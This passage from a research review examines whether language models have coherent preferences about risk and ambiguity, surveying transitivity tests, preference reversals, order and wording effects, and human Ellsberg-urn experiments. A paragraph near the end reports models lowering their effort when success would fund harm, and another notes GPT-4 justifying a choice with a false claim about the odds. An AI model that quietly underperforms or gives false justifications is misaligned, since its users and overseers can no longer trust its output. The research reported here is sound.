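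Predicting held-out win rates is a better test than measuring fit. Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into five groups and predicted each group's win rates from the other four. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with or without the coin toss. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas. They were small or absent for jokes and city populations, which is a reason to doubt figures such as OLMo 3's 4.86 rankings of cities.

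A model can produce several rankings without having several preferences. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its most common one. Cities have a correct order by size, so the rankings reflect confusion about Denver rather than competing values. Inconsistent reasoning about the odds could produce the same statistical pattern in choices between urns.

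### What the test rules out

Chawla and colleagues' test rules out models that give each item one fixed score and add independent, identically distributed shocks. Their claim that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity is too broad, because random utility models in general don't require the shocks to be independent or identically distributed.

A mixture of rankings is itself a random utility model, as Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. In the three-ranking example, suppose an option scores 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third. Each option's score is then a fixed value of 2 plus a shock of −1, 0 or +1, each with probability one third. The shocks have identical distributions but are not independent. When A gets +1, for example, B always gets 0 and C always gets −1. The resulting random utility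 model produces a cycle.

The model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted in *Utility Engineering* can also violate strong stochastic transitivity, because it gives each outcome its own standard deviation. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The formula then gives 92% for A over B and 63% for B over C, but only 74% for A over C because C's utility varies so widely. A violation therefore does not refute this single-ranking model.

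That model does satisfy a weaker condition, moderate stochastic transitivity. As *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) defines it, the share for A over C must be at least as high as the lower of the other two shares. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A beats C at least half of the time. The table compares how often each kind of chooser can pick A over C when A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time.

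| Chooser | Lowest possible share for A over C |
|---|---|
| One score per item, independent and identical shocks | 80% |
| One average score per item, independent bell-curve shocks of different sizes | 60% |
| One ranking, with noise that varies freely between pairs | 50% |
| Any mixture of rankings | 40% |

A share of 70% therefore rules out only the first chooser, while 45% rules out the first three and leaves a mixture of rankings. So full cycles like GPT-OSS's choices about the athlete are much stronger evidence against a single ranking than an average shortfall.

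### Evidence against mixtures

Wasson and colleagues tested single rankings and mixtures directly, and mixtures did worse. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty or fairness. They used six groups of acts and showed every pair in both orders, which produced 60 sets of 21 comparisons. They read each model's probabilities from the first token of its answer, so random sampling did not affect the results.

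A single ranking with noise that could vary between pairs fitted 36 of the 60 sets. In only eight sets did the model follow its ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair. A mixture of rankings fitted 13 sets. A single score with independent, identically distributed shocks cannot fit the other 47 either, because each draw of the shocks produces a ranking, so such a score is a special case of a mixture. The results agree with those of Chawla and colleagues in rejecting this kind of score, but they support a different replacement.

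Reversing the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all groups and both orders, the averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. The average for Gemini 2.5 Flash fitted a mixture even though none of its 12 separate sets did. An average of mixtures is always another mixture, so pooling can make choices fit a mixture when the separate sets do not, but never the reverse. This is a serious concern for the numbers of rankings that Chawla and colleagues inferred from pooled answers, though not for their tests that kept the wording and order fixed.

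Two differences between the experiments might explain the disagreement. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off, while several of the models in the other experiment reasoned before answering. Wasson and colleagues also counted all but the smallest departures from the triangle inequality as failures.

### From gambles to urns

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) ran a similar comparison on gambles with known odds. Ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, now several generations old, chose between gambles such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of $4.75. Out of 300 combinations of model, gambles and wording, they found substantial evidence against a mixture of rankings in ten and against weak stochastic transitivity in one. The mixture was usually better supported than weak stochastic transitivity.

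That result in favor of mixtures may be weak evidence about the models' attitudes. Song and colleagues pooled both presentation orders, so a model that always chooses the same position appears to split evenly on every pair. Even splits fall well within the triangle inequality but exactly on the boundary of weak stochastic transitivity, so a mixture looks like the better description of a model that is ignoring the gambles.

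Nobody has run these tests on ambiguous bets, but the distinction affects how to interpret the results. Suppose a model chooses the known urn in 70% of runs. It may have one weak preference, with a gap of about 0.85 between the two options' scores at temperature 1. Or it may have two firm attitudes, avoiding unknown odds in 70% of runs and seeking them in the other 30%, in which case it is unclear whether the average describes any preference the model has.

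If the model answers with a single token, a fixed prompt always produces the same scores, apart from rounding. Nothing varies before the software draws the token, so a 70% share for the known urn on that prompt reflects one weak lean rather than a mix of two firm attitudes. A mix requires something that varies before the draw. In a reasoning model, this could be the text it writes before answering. Across a set of prompts, it could be the wording, if seven wordings out of ten lead firmly to the known urn and three lead firmly to the unknown one.

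Asking about red and black in separate runs would not distinguish the two explanations. Under either explanation, the model would show the Ellsberg pattern in 49% of pairs and its mirror image in 9%. The other 42% would look consistent with subjective expected utility (SEU), even if neither attitude is consistent with it.

Changing the known odds could distinguish a mix of two attitudes from a single weak lean. Suppose the matching probability is 30% for the ambiguity-averse attitude and 70% for the ambiguity-seeking one. With a mix, the model would choose the known urn 70% of the time when that urn held 31 to 69 winning balls, and every time when it held more than 70. With a single weak lean, the share would rise gradually. If each extra winning ball added 0.1 to the score gap, the model would choose the known urn 46% of the time with 40 winning balls, 70% with 50 and 86% with 60.

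## Does the same attitude appear when the question is asked differently?

A model's attitude often changes when the question is asked differently. Models that choose the safer of two gambles frequently put a higher price on the riskier one, and the wording, the order of the options or an irrelevant picture can change what they choose. Nearly all of the evidence on models concerns risk, time or other kinds of choice rather than ambiguity. The evidence on ambiguity comes from people, who also reverse their preferences when the question changes.

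### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

A preregistered experiment from 2026 gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and DeepSeek V4-Pro 28 pairs of gambles. Each pair set a likely small prize against an unlikely large one, such as an 80% chance of $5 against a 20% chance of $20. The prompts stated all the odds, so the experiment tested attitudes to risk. In one session the model chose between the two gambles. In separate sessions, with no memory of that choice, it named a selling price for each. The experimenter asked every question ten times in each of three formats, at both the lowest and highest reasoning settings of each model. Including eight control pairs, the experiment used 25,920 calls.

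Let c be the share of runs in which the model chooses the safer gamble, and v the share of price comparisons in which the safer gamble gets the higher price, counting ties as half. A choice and a price comparison picked at random disagree with probability

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

The term c(1 − v) covers choosing the safer gamble but pricing the riskier one higher, and (1 − c)v covers choosing the riskier gamble but pricing the safer one higher. If c is 0.8 and v is 0.35, the inconsistency is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59.

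That number alone is weak evidence of a reversal, since a model that answered at random would score 0.5. The choices and prices come from separate sessions, so no choice is linked to a particular price, and pairing them at random creates some disagreement. The experimenter therefore calculated the least disagreement possible under any pairing. In the example, at most 35% of the pairs can agree on the safer gamble and at most 20% on the riskier one, so at least 45% must conflict. In general, the inconsistency cannot fall below |c − v|.

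If choices and prices were equally noisy readings of the same lean, c and v would be equal and this lower bound would be zero. Small samples blur the picture, because with ten answers per question chance alone could produce an average gap of up to about 18 percentage points. The measured lower bounds were well above that. These are the results for the main format, which gave the odds as decimals:

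| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

Most of the inconsistency that reasoning removed was noise. A more favorable pairing could eliminate the gap between the total inconsistency and its lower bound. Reasoning shrank this gap from 14.2 points to 3.6 but reduced the lower bound by only 7.1 points. At the highest reasoning settings, almost nine tenths of the inconsistency would have remained under any pairing.

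Noise could still produce this result if a model has a single ranking but prices gambles less reliably than it chooses between them. If it chose the safer gamble 95% of the time and priced it higher 60% of the time, the lower bound would be 35%. The common reversal would appear in 38% of pairs and the opposite one in 3%, much as in the actual results at low reasoning, even though this hypothetical model favours the safer gamble by both methods. Studies of people usually compare how often the two kinds of reversal occur, as *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) explains, and unequal noise can distort that comparison in the same way. The ranking has clearly flipped only when the model favours the safer gamble more than half the time by one method and less than half the time by the other, as with 80% and 35%.

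Inconsistency was low in the control pairs, where one gamble was plainly better than the other, so the models were not simply bad at comparing gambles. A more likely explanation is that choosing draws attention to the probabilities, while naming a dollar price draws attention to the size of the prize. The models may also have learned the pattern from published examples of preference reversal.

Whether models see the gambles one at a time or side by side may also matter. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, models rated how the outcomes of gambles would feel. They gave gains more weight than equal losses when rating each outcome alone, but this asymmetry largely disappeared when they chose between options side by side.

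The results of an urn experiment using prices could therefore contradict those of one using choices. Prices would also help distinguish ambiguity aversion from tie-breaking. A model that picks the known urn only to break a tie should put the same price on a $100 bet from either urn, whereas the maxmin chooser with the 30-to-70 range would price the bet at $50 for the known urn and $30 for the unknown one.

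### People reverse their preferences too

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found the same reversal in people in the early 1970s. Someone who reads model choices as preferences can reply that reversals don't rule out preferences in models unless they also rule them out in people.

People reverse their preferences at least as often when the odds are unknown. In *Preference reversals under ambiguity*, people chose between gambles whose chances of winning were known only to lie within a range, and then priced them. They reversed their preferences more strongly than when they knew the chance was the midpoint of that range.

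Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker (2011), in *Preference Reversals for Ambiguity Aversion*, found that people's attitude to ambiguity can reverse when they are asked to price bets instead of choosing between them. Almost nobody would pay more for an ambiguous bet than for one with known odds, even among people who had just chosen the ambiguous bet. Most of those people would have paid more for the bet they turned down. They attribute this to loss aversion, which affects prices because being asked to pay changes the point from which people count gains and losses. They conclude that studies based on willingness to pay overestimate ambiguity aversion.

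The reply supports the general idea that an inconsistent chooser can have preferences, but it does little to defend any particular measurement. Trautmann and colleagues examined how the method of measurement had affected both the choices and the prices. The share of known-urn choices from a single type of question needs the same scrutiny, whether the chooser is a person or a model.

The comparison with people is also inexact, because Lichtenstein and Slovic found contradictions within individual people's answers, while the model experiment compared answers from separate sessions. A model could be consistent within each session but switch rankings between sessions, which would make it look inconsistent overall.

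### Odds in words instead of figures

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, offered seven models a choice between a stated chance of winning $100 and a chance described in words, such as "likely". They varied the stated chance from 5% to 95% to find the vaguely described bet's matching probability, the stated chance at which the model chose each option half of the time. The table shows some of the results, with people's numerical estimates of the same phrases for comparison.

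| Phrase | People | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 88% | 83% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Likely | 80% | 42% | 5% | 65% | 50% | 46% |
| Uncertain | 50% | 35% | 36% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| Unlikely | 25% | 33% | 20% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The lowest stated chance was 5%, so a value below 5% means that the model usually preferred even a 5% chance to the one described in words. Three of these models preferred a 5% chance of $100 to an "uncertain" chance, which people take to mean about 50%. If the models read the word as people do, this would be an extreme and costly aversion to vague odds.

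But a model that understands "uncertain" to mean "improbable" would make the same choices without any dislike of vagueness. Wang and colleagues treat the numbers as the meanings of the words, but their experiment cannot separate a word's meaning from the model's attitude toward vagueness. The prompt also always listed the stated chance first, so position bias could have lowered the values. Qwen2.5-7B's answers make little sense under either interpretation, since it valued "likely" at 5% and "unlikely" at 20%.

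The researchers then tested whether the models' attitudes to risk stay the same when words replace numbers. They gave five of the models 35 choices between lotteries, sampled each choice 256 times at temperature 0.7, and fitted the answers to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. Its parameters include the curvature of the value of money, which governs risk aversion, and the weight of losses relative to gains. They repeated this four times with words in place of some or all of the percentages.

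For most models, the curvature changed little, but the weight on losses varied. In Qwen2.5-32B, the curvature was 0.60 with figures and between 0.56 and 0.65 with words. Its weight on losses was 1.21 with figures and ranged from 0.95 (about equal to gains) to 2.01 (about double) with words.

Part of this change in the parameters may come from replacing percentages with phrases that didn't match them. For Qwen2.5-32B, "somewhat likely" and "almost certain" replaced chances of 10% and 90%, but the probabilities the model matched to those phrases were 32% and 68% after rescaling to add up to 100%. The fit used the rescaled probabilities, but the model was still choosing between different lotteries than before. The match was much closer for Qwen2.5-14B, and its parameters also changed, although prospect theory had fitted that model poorly even when the chances were given as percentages.

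Urn prompts have the same problem. "An unspecified ratio", "an unknown mix" and "uncertain odds" all describe ambiguity to a human reader, but a model may treat one of them as a hint that the bet is bad. If a model chose the known urn most of the time under only one of these phrases, that would be evidence of an effect of the wording rather than of a general aversion to ambiguity.

### Odds shown as a history of outcomes

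An experimenter can let the chooser infer the odds from past results instead of stating them. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* compared three pairs of gambles with stated odds to versions that listed 20 or 100 past payoffs. It tested 20 models and also 360 people. Each model answered 324 questions, ten times each at temperature 1. The questions covered both orders, gains and losses, and three kinds of requested explanation.

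All the models moved away from maximising expected payoff when they saw histories. The shift was modest for leading reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and large for conversational ones. One parameter fitted to the choices measures how firmly they follow the estimated values. For gains, it fell from 181 to 11 in DeepSeek-Chat, a conversational model, but rose from 832 to 1,000, the highest value the fit allowed, in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. These estimates are imprecise, but the raw choices also differed between the two kinds of model. The smaller open reasoning models shifted more than the leading ones, most of them considerably.

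A model can change its choice without changing its attitude. One pair of gambles offered a 33% chance of $100 or a 34% chance of $96, worth $33 and $32.64 on average. In a history of 20 payoffs, each gamble's average typically differs from its true value by about $10, so the sample can easily favour the slightly worse gamble. A model that followed the sample would then appear to have changed its attitude.

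A history also leaves the odds somewhat ambiguous, because the chooser has to estimate them from limited evidence. Ert and Trautmann, in *Sampling Experience Reverses Preferences for Ambiguity*, found that people's usual preference for known odds reversed when they could first sample outcomes from the ambiguous option. What people learned about the odds from sampling explained only part of the change. None of the three urn experiments on models showed the models any draws from the unknown urn, so their results apply to ambiguity that a model reads about and may not apply to ambiguity that it can reduce by observation.

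### Order, labels and paraphrases

The widest test of order and labels concerns time preference. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave 30 models 960 prompts each. Every prompt offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. The researchers varied the order of the options, their labels, the size of the later payment, the surrounding scenario and the date by which the money had to be useful. The table shows how often five of the models chose the later payment when the prompt set no such deadline.

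| Model | Later payment listed second | Later payment listed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% | 96% |

Haiku and Sonnet mostly chose whichever option came second, which made their averages look like mild patience. Opus and GPT-5.4 did favour the later payment. Changing the labels from a and b to x and y made little difference to most models.

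Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 passes the order test in this table but fails it elsewhere. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the six-month payment could arrive in time. The model then chose the same payment in both orders in no more than 6% of cases, and otherwise took whichever was listed first. Stability under reordering therefore depends on both the model and the question. Stability on another task would not establish it for an urn experiment, and both orders would have to be checked again whenever the number of balls or the size of the prize changed.

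Paraphrasing can distort results as much as reordering. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) used models' choices to estimate how much they would pay for particular features, and found that the estimates varied widely when the prompts were reworded. A matching probability for ambiguity would also be inferred from choices, so reporting one figure from one wording would suggest more precision than the method has.

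### Images that move choices but not stated probabilities

Under subjective expected utility (SEU), a chooser's probabilities and utilities determine its choices. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, tested the link between probabilities and choices in eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Each model played 100 blocks of six rounds. In every round it chose between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that paid or lost $10. A good stock paid 75% of the time and a bad one 25%, and the model had to infer from the results which kind it had. If p is the probability that the stock is good, the stock's expected payoff is 10p − 5 dollars, so a chooser who maximises expected payoff should buy it only when p is above 0.8.

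Before each choice, the model saw an image, such as a celebrating athlete or a crime scene, and described what the image brought to mind. The instructions said the image had nothing to do with the investment. Zheng sorted the images into ten groups by how positive human volunteers had rated them.

Each step up the ten groups raised the share of stock choices by 1.68 percentage points. Zheng multiplies this by ten to get an effect of 16.8 points, but the top and bottom groups are nine steps apart, so the difference between them is about 15 points. The same step raised the stated probability that the stock was good by 0.0003, which is indistinguishable from zero. Those probabilities stayed close to the correct ones throughout. The effect on choices was weaker in the GPT-5 series.

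The timing of the questions explains some of the contrast. The models normally made their choice soon after seeing the image, but stated their probability only after the round's result. When Zheng asked for the probability immediately after the image, the image had a small but significant effect on the stated probability too. Choices were still much more sensitive to the images than the stated probabilities could justify. Telling the models to base their choice only on their stated probability did not close this gap.

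The experiment is closer to risk than to ambiguity, because the results determine a correct probability. But it also affects how to interpret urn choices, because Zheng's models stated sensible probabilities and then chose against them for irrelevant reasons, such as a photograph. Suppose a model takes the known urn for a bet on red and, when asked, puts the probability of red in the unknown urn at 50%. That answer doesn't establish that the model dislikes ambiguity rather than suspecting a shortage of red balls, because the model may not have used that number when it chose.

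### Stated principles, choices and effort

Asking a model directly about its attitude is no more reliable. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions about principles, six of them about risk, and matched each with concrete choices where the principle applied. They asked each general question in ten paraphrases. They then measured the difference between how often a model endorsed its favoured principle in general and how often it followed it in the concrete cases. A model that endorsed risk neutrality 90% of the time and followed it 45% of the time would score 0.45.

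On risk, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.466 and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.260. GPT-4.1's scores on the six questions ranged from 0.169 to the maximum of 1. The researchers left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, though it did choose in the concrete cases.

Some of these differences are not inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, then declined to swerve a car into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, but a sensible principle can permit the first and forbid the second. Their results are better evidence that a model's general statements predict its choices poorly than that its choices are incoherent. A model whose stated attitude towards ambiguity is neutral could easily still choose the urn with known odds every time.

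Choices may also fail to predict what a model does outside the choice task. Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote no better when a highly ranked outcome was at stake. Their tasks could detect extra effort, so an insensitive test does not explain this result. When the prompt simply urged the model to do its best, judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, and the improvement was clear in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Telling a model that it was "world-class" rather than "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2%. The models also responded to some consequences, as the win rate fell to 40.5% when success would fund something harmful.

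A model's preference for the urn with known odds could predict its answers to other urn questions without affecting how it handles unknown odds in its work.

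## Could a steady lean towards known odds be something other than a preference?

A steady lean towards known odds does not have to be a preference about ambiguity. A chooser could take the known urn nearly every time because it has memorised the textbook answer, misunderstands the bet, suspects someone rigged the unknown urn, or believes that urn holds fewer winning balls. Memorisation is mainly a problem with models, whose training text almost certainly includes Ellsberg's problem and the usual human answer. Economists and psychologists have argued about the other three explanations for decades, and nearly all the evidence on them comes from studies of people.

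| Explanation | Why the chooser takes the known urn | What should weaken the lean |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The question is famous and so is the answer | Unfamiliar content that disguises the problem |
| Suspicion | Someone who knows the mix may have arranged it against the bettor | A filling procedure that nobody controls |
| Misunderstanding | The chooser has the chances wrong | An explanation of the chances |
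| Pessimistic belief | The winning colour seems scarce | A bet on the other colour |
| Attitude to ambiguity | The chooser dislikes not knowing the odds | Information about the mix, or much better odds in the unknown urn |

### Recall of a famous problem

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) used a design that can separate recall from a standing tendency. Bose ran each classic psychology experiment with and without its name in the prompt, and with either the textbook content or invented content with the same structure. If a model is recalling a result, the effect should shrink when the content is new.

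One task was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give the same obviously wrong answer before the subject responds. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model conformed in 83% of trials with the textbook content and 39% with invented content. In another task, the model chose between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everyone, with the outcomes described either as lives saved or as deaths. Naming the experiment raised the effect of this wording from 2 to 62 percentage points. With invented content it rose to 79 points, so the model was not just repeating the textbook figure, although it may have known what such experiments are supposed to find. Bose cautions that this comparison is based on one pair of scenarios.

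Without the name, the model took the certain option almost every time under both descriptions. A strong lean can therefore appear without any explicit cue that the task is an experiment. But the tasks all used known odds and did not include Ellsberg's problem, so the results do not show whether models recognise that problem.

Changing the number of balls is unlikely to disguise an urn problem. *LLM economicus?* (2024) reworded the original economic games and checked that models understood them, but could not rule out memorised answers. Nobandegani and colleagues suggest inventing new versions of Ellsberg's problem, showing that they produce the paradox in people, and only then giving them to models.

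The indirect evidence is mixed. GPT-4 made both of the typical human choices in Ellsberg's problems but justified one with a false statement about the odds, which is consistent with a memorised answer and an improvised explanation. Yet it did not give the typical human answers to Allais's problems, which are about as well known. Bini and colleagues found a similar split across their questions. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six questions about preferences, and the newer Claude 3 Opus to four. On ten questions about probability and belief, where people typically make mistakes, Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten.

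Models' memory of how people answer cannot explain both trends, but their memory of what textbooks recommend might. Textbooks usually present people's typical answers to probability questions as errors, while many economists consider it defensible to favor known odds in Ellsberg's problem.

Models also fail to reproduce the variety of human answers. In *Just Be Human*, Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026) gave eleven psychology questions, including an urn problem, to 914 people and 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. A simple classifier that saw only the answers could tell people from models almost perfectly, even for models missing from its training data. A model that always gave the most common human answer would be easy to detect this way, but many other habits would also make a model easy to detect. The result also does not isolate the urn question.

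### Suspicion about who filled the urn

Suppose a chooser thinks that whoever filled the unknown urn wants her to lose. She expects it to hold only 40 balls of whichever color she bets on, red or black, so she takes the known urn both times.

These beliefs would contradict each other if both bets used the same urn, filled in advance, but they are consistent if each bet has its own urn, which is a natural way to read two separate prompts. Asking a model about both colours therefore rules out a general belief that red is scarce, but not a suspicion that whichever colour pays is scarce. A chooser with that suspicion can produce the whole Ellsberg pattern while following subjective expected utility (SEU).

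Chen argues that something like this happens in typical human experiments, because the experimenter knows or could know the mix and the subject does not. Avoiding bets against better-informed people is sensible in ordinary life, and subjects may follow the same rule in the laboratory, where it no longer applies.

To remove the imbalance, Chen had participants generate the ambiguity themselves. In 16 sessions with 418 people in Zurich, each person sent the others one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley. Participants could then bet on a symbol, which won if most of the others had sent it, or on a fair coin. They favoured the ambiguous bets in 14 of the 16 sessions. Demand for the ambiguous bets was also higher in a second experiment, which used draws from a virtual urn filled with the symbols and paid people according to the bet they chose.

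But the participants may have thought the ambiguous bets had better odds. They tended to bet on the symbol they had sent, which makes sense if they expected others to think like them. In one paid session, 60% of the 30 participants sent the same symbol, so a bet on it would have won about 60% of the time. Chen accepts that such beliefs could have outweighed slight ambiguity aversion.

Other experiments that tried to remove suspicion had conflicting results. Oechssler and Roomets had volunteers hammer nails into a board without knowing why. Balls bounced down through the nails into bags, and the counts determined the contents of the urn. According to Chen, ambiguity aversion was about as common with this urn as when an experimenter controls the mix, although the subjects knew that the aim was to make the contents unpredictable, which may have put them off. Chen also cites an experiment by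 Li, Turmunkh and Wakker in which fellow participants filled the urn and the aversion disappeared. Suspicion probably explains part of people's ambiguity aversion, but the result with the mechanical urn makes it hard to attribute all of it to suspicion.

A model has no money at stake, but it could have learned from human writing that a bet with undisclosed odds is usually a bad one. If so, its lean towards known odds should weaken when the prompt describes a fair procedure for filling the urn.

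### Misunderstanding the bet

A chooser can defeat a rigged urn with a coin. If the unknown urn contains only green and yellow balls, and g is the share of green ones, betting on green after heads and yellow after tails wins with probability

½·g + ½·(1 − g) = ½,

whatever the mix. The statistician Howard Raiffa made this argument in 1961. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, used it to test whether people understand Ellsberg's problem.

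Their known urn held 49 white balls and 51 red ones. Each of 364 people made a single bet, on white from the known urn or on green or yellow from the unknown one. Some had a fourth option, in which a third party tossed a fair coin to decide whether the experimenter placed the bet on green or yellow. Betting on white violates SEU, because either green or yellow must have a probability of at least 50%. When the coin is available, betting on white also violates every classical model of ambiguity aversion, including maxmin. These models rule out any option that is worse than another under every possible mix, and the coin gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix, compared with 49% for white.

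Some participants first watched one or both of two short videos. One explained that the coin gives a 50% chance whichever ball comes out. The other explained that once the coin has landed, the chance of winning is unknown again. Both were accurate, and neither recommended a bet.

| Before choosing | Bet on white, no coin option | Bet on white, coin option | Took the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 45% | 37% | 26% |
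| Video on the coin's 50% chance | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| Video on the unknown chance after the toss | Not run | 41% | 41% |
| Both videos | 58% | 23% | 55% |

The description already contained all the payoff information in the videos, so the videos should not have affected anyone who already understood the problem. But they clearly changed people's choices when the coin was an option. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that many people answer the standard problem without fully understanding it, and that economists should be careful about inferring preferences directly from their answers.

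Better understanding did not make everyone follow SEU, however. Among those who saw both videos and had no coin option, 58% bet on white. The rise from 45% could be chance (p = 0.14), but it gives no sign that explanation removes the aversion. With the coin option, 23% bet on white. That difference is too large to be chance, although the researchers added the test after seeing the data. As we would expect from an attitude to ambiguity, people who had heard both arguments tended to accept slightly worse known odds when the only alternatives were ambiguous, and to reject them when they could get better odds that were also known.

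Their earlier experiment, *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, involved choices harder to explain this way. It used the same two urns, but participants would see two balls, drawn with replacement from the unknown urn, before the bet took effect. They chose in advance which colour to bet on after each possible result. Seventeen of the 27 chose white for both mixed results, green then yellow and yellow then green.

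Mixed results in the two orders are equally likely, each with probability g(1 − g). Someone who bets on green after one and yellow after the other has a total chance of winning in these cases of

g(1 − g)·g + g(1 − g)·(1 − g) = g(1 − g).

Betting on white after both gives 2 × 0.49 × g(1 − g), or 0.98·g(1 − g), which is smaller for any urn that contains both colours. The order of the draws can take the place of a coin toss.

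Fifteen of the 17 said they would also have bet on white without the extra draws, compared with two of the nine whose choices fitted subjective expected utility (SEU). The researchers argue that both choices have the same cause, which classical models cannot capture. A simpler possibility is that hardly anyone notices that the order of two draws works like a coin toss, in which case the choice reflects a mistake rather than an attitude to ambiguity.

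Other research links ambiguity aversion to difficulty with compound lotteries, in which one random event determines the odds of the next. Yoram Halevy found in 2007 that people who were sensitive to ambiguity almost always failed to combine such odds correctly. Later work found a weaker link. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which an intervention designed to reduce aversion to compound risk had no effect on ambiguity aversion. If the same mistake caused both aversions, correcting it should have reduced both.

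### A bet that ambiguity can only improve

Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, offered people a bet that rules out several explanations together. The known urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and the unknown urn has an unspecified mix. The player draws a ball, puts it back, draws again from the same urn, and wins $3 if the colours match. If p is the share of red balls, the chance of winning is

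p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)².

With 60 red and 40 blue balls, the chance of winning is 52%. The squared term cannot be negative, so the unknown urn never gives less than 50%, which is what the known urn always gives. Rigging the unknown urn cannot hurt the player, because any uneven mix raises the chance of winning. A belief that red is scarce therefore makes the bet more attractive. Even a maxmin chooser has no reason to avoid the unknown urn, since its worst case is an even mix.

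People still avoided it. The 708 participants, recruited to be representative of Americans by age and gender, stated the amount of money they considered as good as each bet.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| One ball from the known urn, matching a chosen colour | 50% | $1.18 |
| Two matching balls from the known urn | 50% | $1.10 |
| Two matching balls from the unknown urn | At least 50% | $1.01 |

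The paper's abstract reports that 55% of people valued the one-ball known bet above the two-ball unknown bet, while its introduction reports that 45% valued the two-ball known bet above that same unknown bet. The 45% figure is the fairer measure of ambiguity aversion, because the two bets it compares differ only in the urn. About half of the 17-cent gap between the one-ball known bet and the two-ball unknown bet appears when the player draws two balls instead of one from the known urn, which involves no ambiguity.

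Even the 45% includes some people who were indifferent and gave slightly different values by accident. But the average difference of almost nine cents between the two urns is much too large to be chance.

To test whether people realise that an uneven mix helps them, Jabarian and Lazarus told 179 participants more about the unknown urn and asked them to value it again. The average value was $0.99 for an urn with 40 to 60 red balls, $1.32 for 60 to 100, and $2.08 for 95 to 100, and 147 participants ranked the three urns correctly or gave ties. Half of the group saw these examples before the main bets, yet the group as a whole was no less averse to the unknown urn than other participants were. The comparison is diluted because the other half saw the examples afterwards, but the examples are still unlikely to have removed the aversion completely.

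This evidence rules out the most basic misunderstanding but not all of them. It is easy to see that an urn with 95 red balls will probably produce a match, but harder to work out that an urn with an unknown mix must be at least as good as an even one. If every mix is equally likely, the unknown urn wins about two thirds of the time, whereas an urn with 40 to 60 red balls wins about 51% of the time. The participants who valued both urns valued them almost equally, at $0.97 and $0.99. Either they disliked the wider range of possibilities enough to cancel out a large advantage, or they did not see the advantage.

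Some people may also have treated the two draws as coming from different mixes. A maxmin chooser who thinks each draw could come from a different urn with 30 to 70 red balls would assume the worst case, 70 red in one and 30 in the other, which gives only a 42% chance of a match. Ordinary ambiguity aversion would then explain the choice. Jabarian and Lazarus also offered a bet on two separately filled unknown urns. People valued it about the same as two draws from one unknown urn, so the experiment could not rule out this mistake.

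A dislike of complexity could also explain the lean. The 2022 version of *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* reports a correlation of 0.95 between avoiding the two-ball unknown bet and avoiding a one-ball bet on an urn whose mix was set by a fair lottery. The second bet has a known 50% chance of winning, but it is resolved in two stages. The correlation is probably somewhat inflated, because both measures are calculated by subtracting from the value of the same simple bet. Still, people who disliked the ambiguous bet also tended to dislike complicated bets with known odds, which casts doubt on Jabarian and Lazarus's conclusion that people avoid ambiguity for its own sake.

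### Pessimistic and imprecise beliefs

Dgani and colleagues asked only about drawing a black ball from an urn, and Tak and colleagues offered bets only on red, so neither experiment can separate pessimism about one colour from an attitude to ambiguity.

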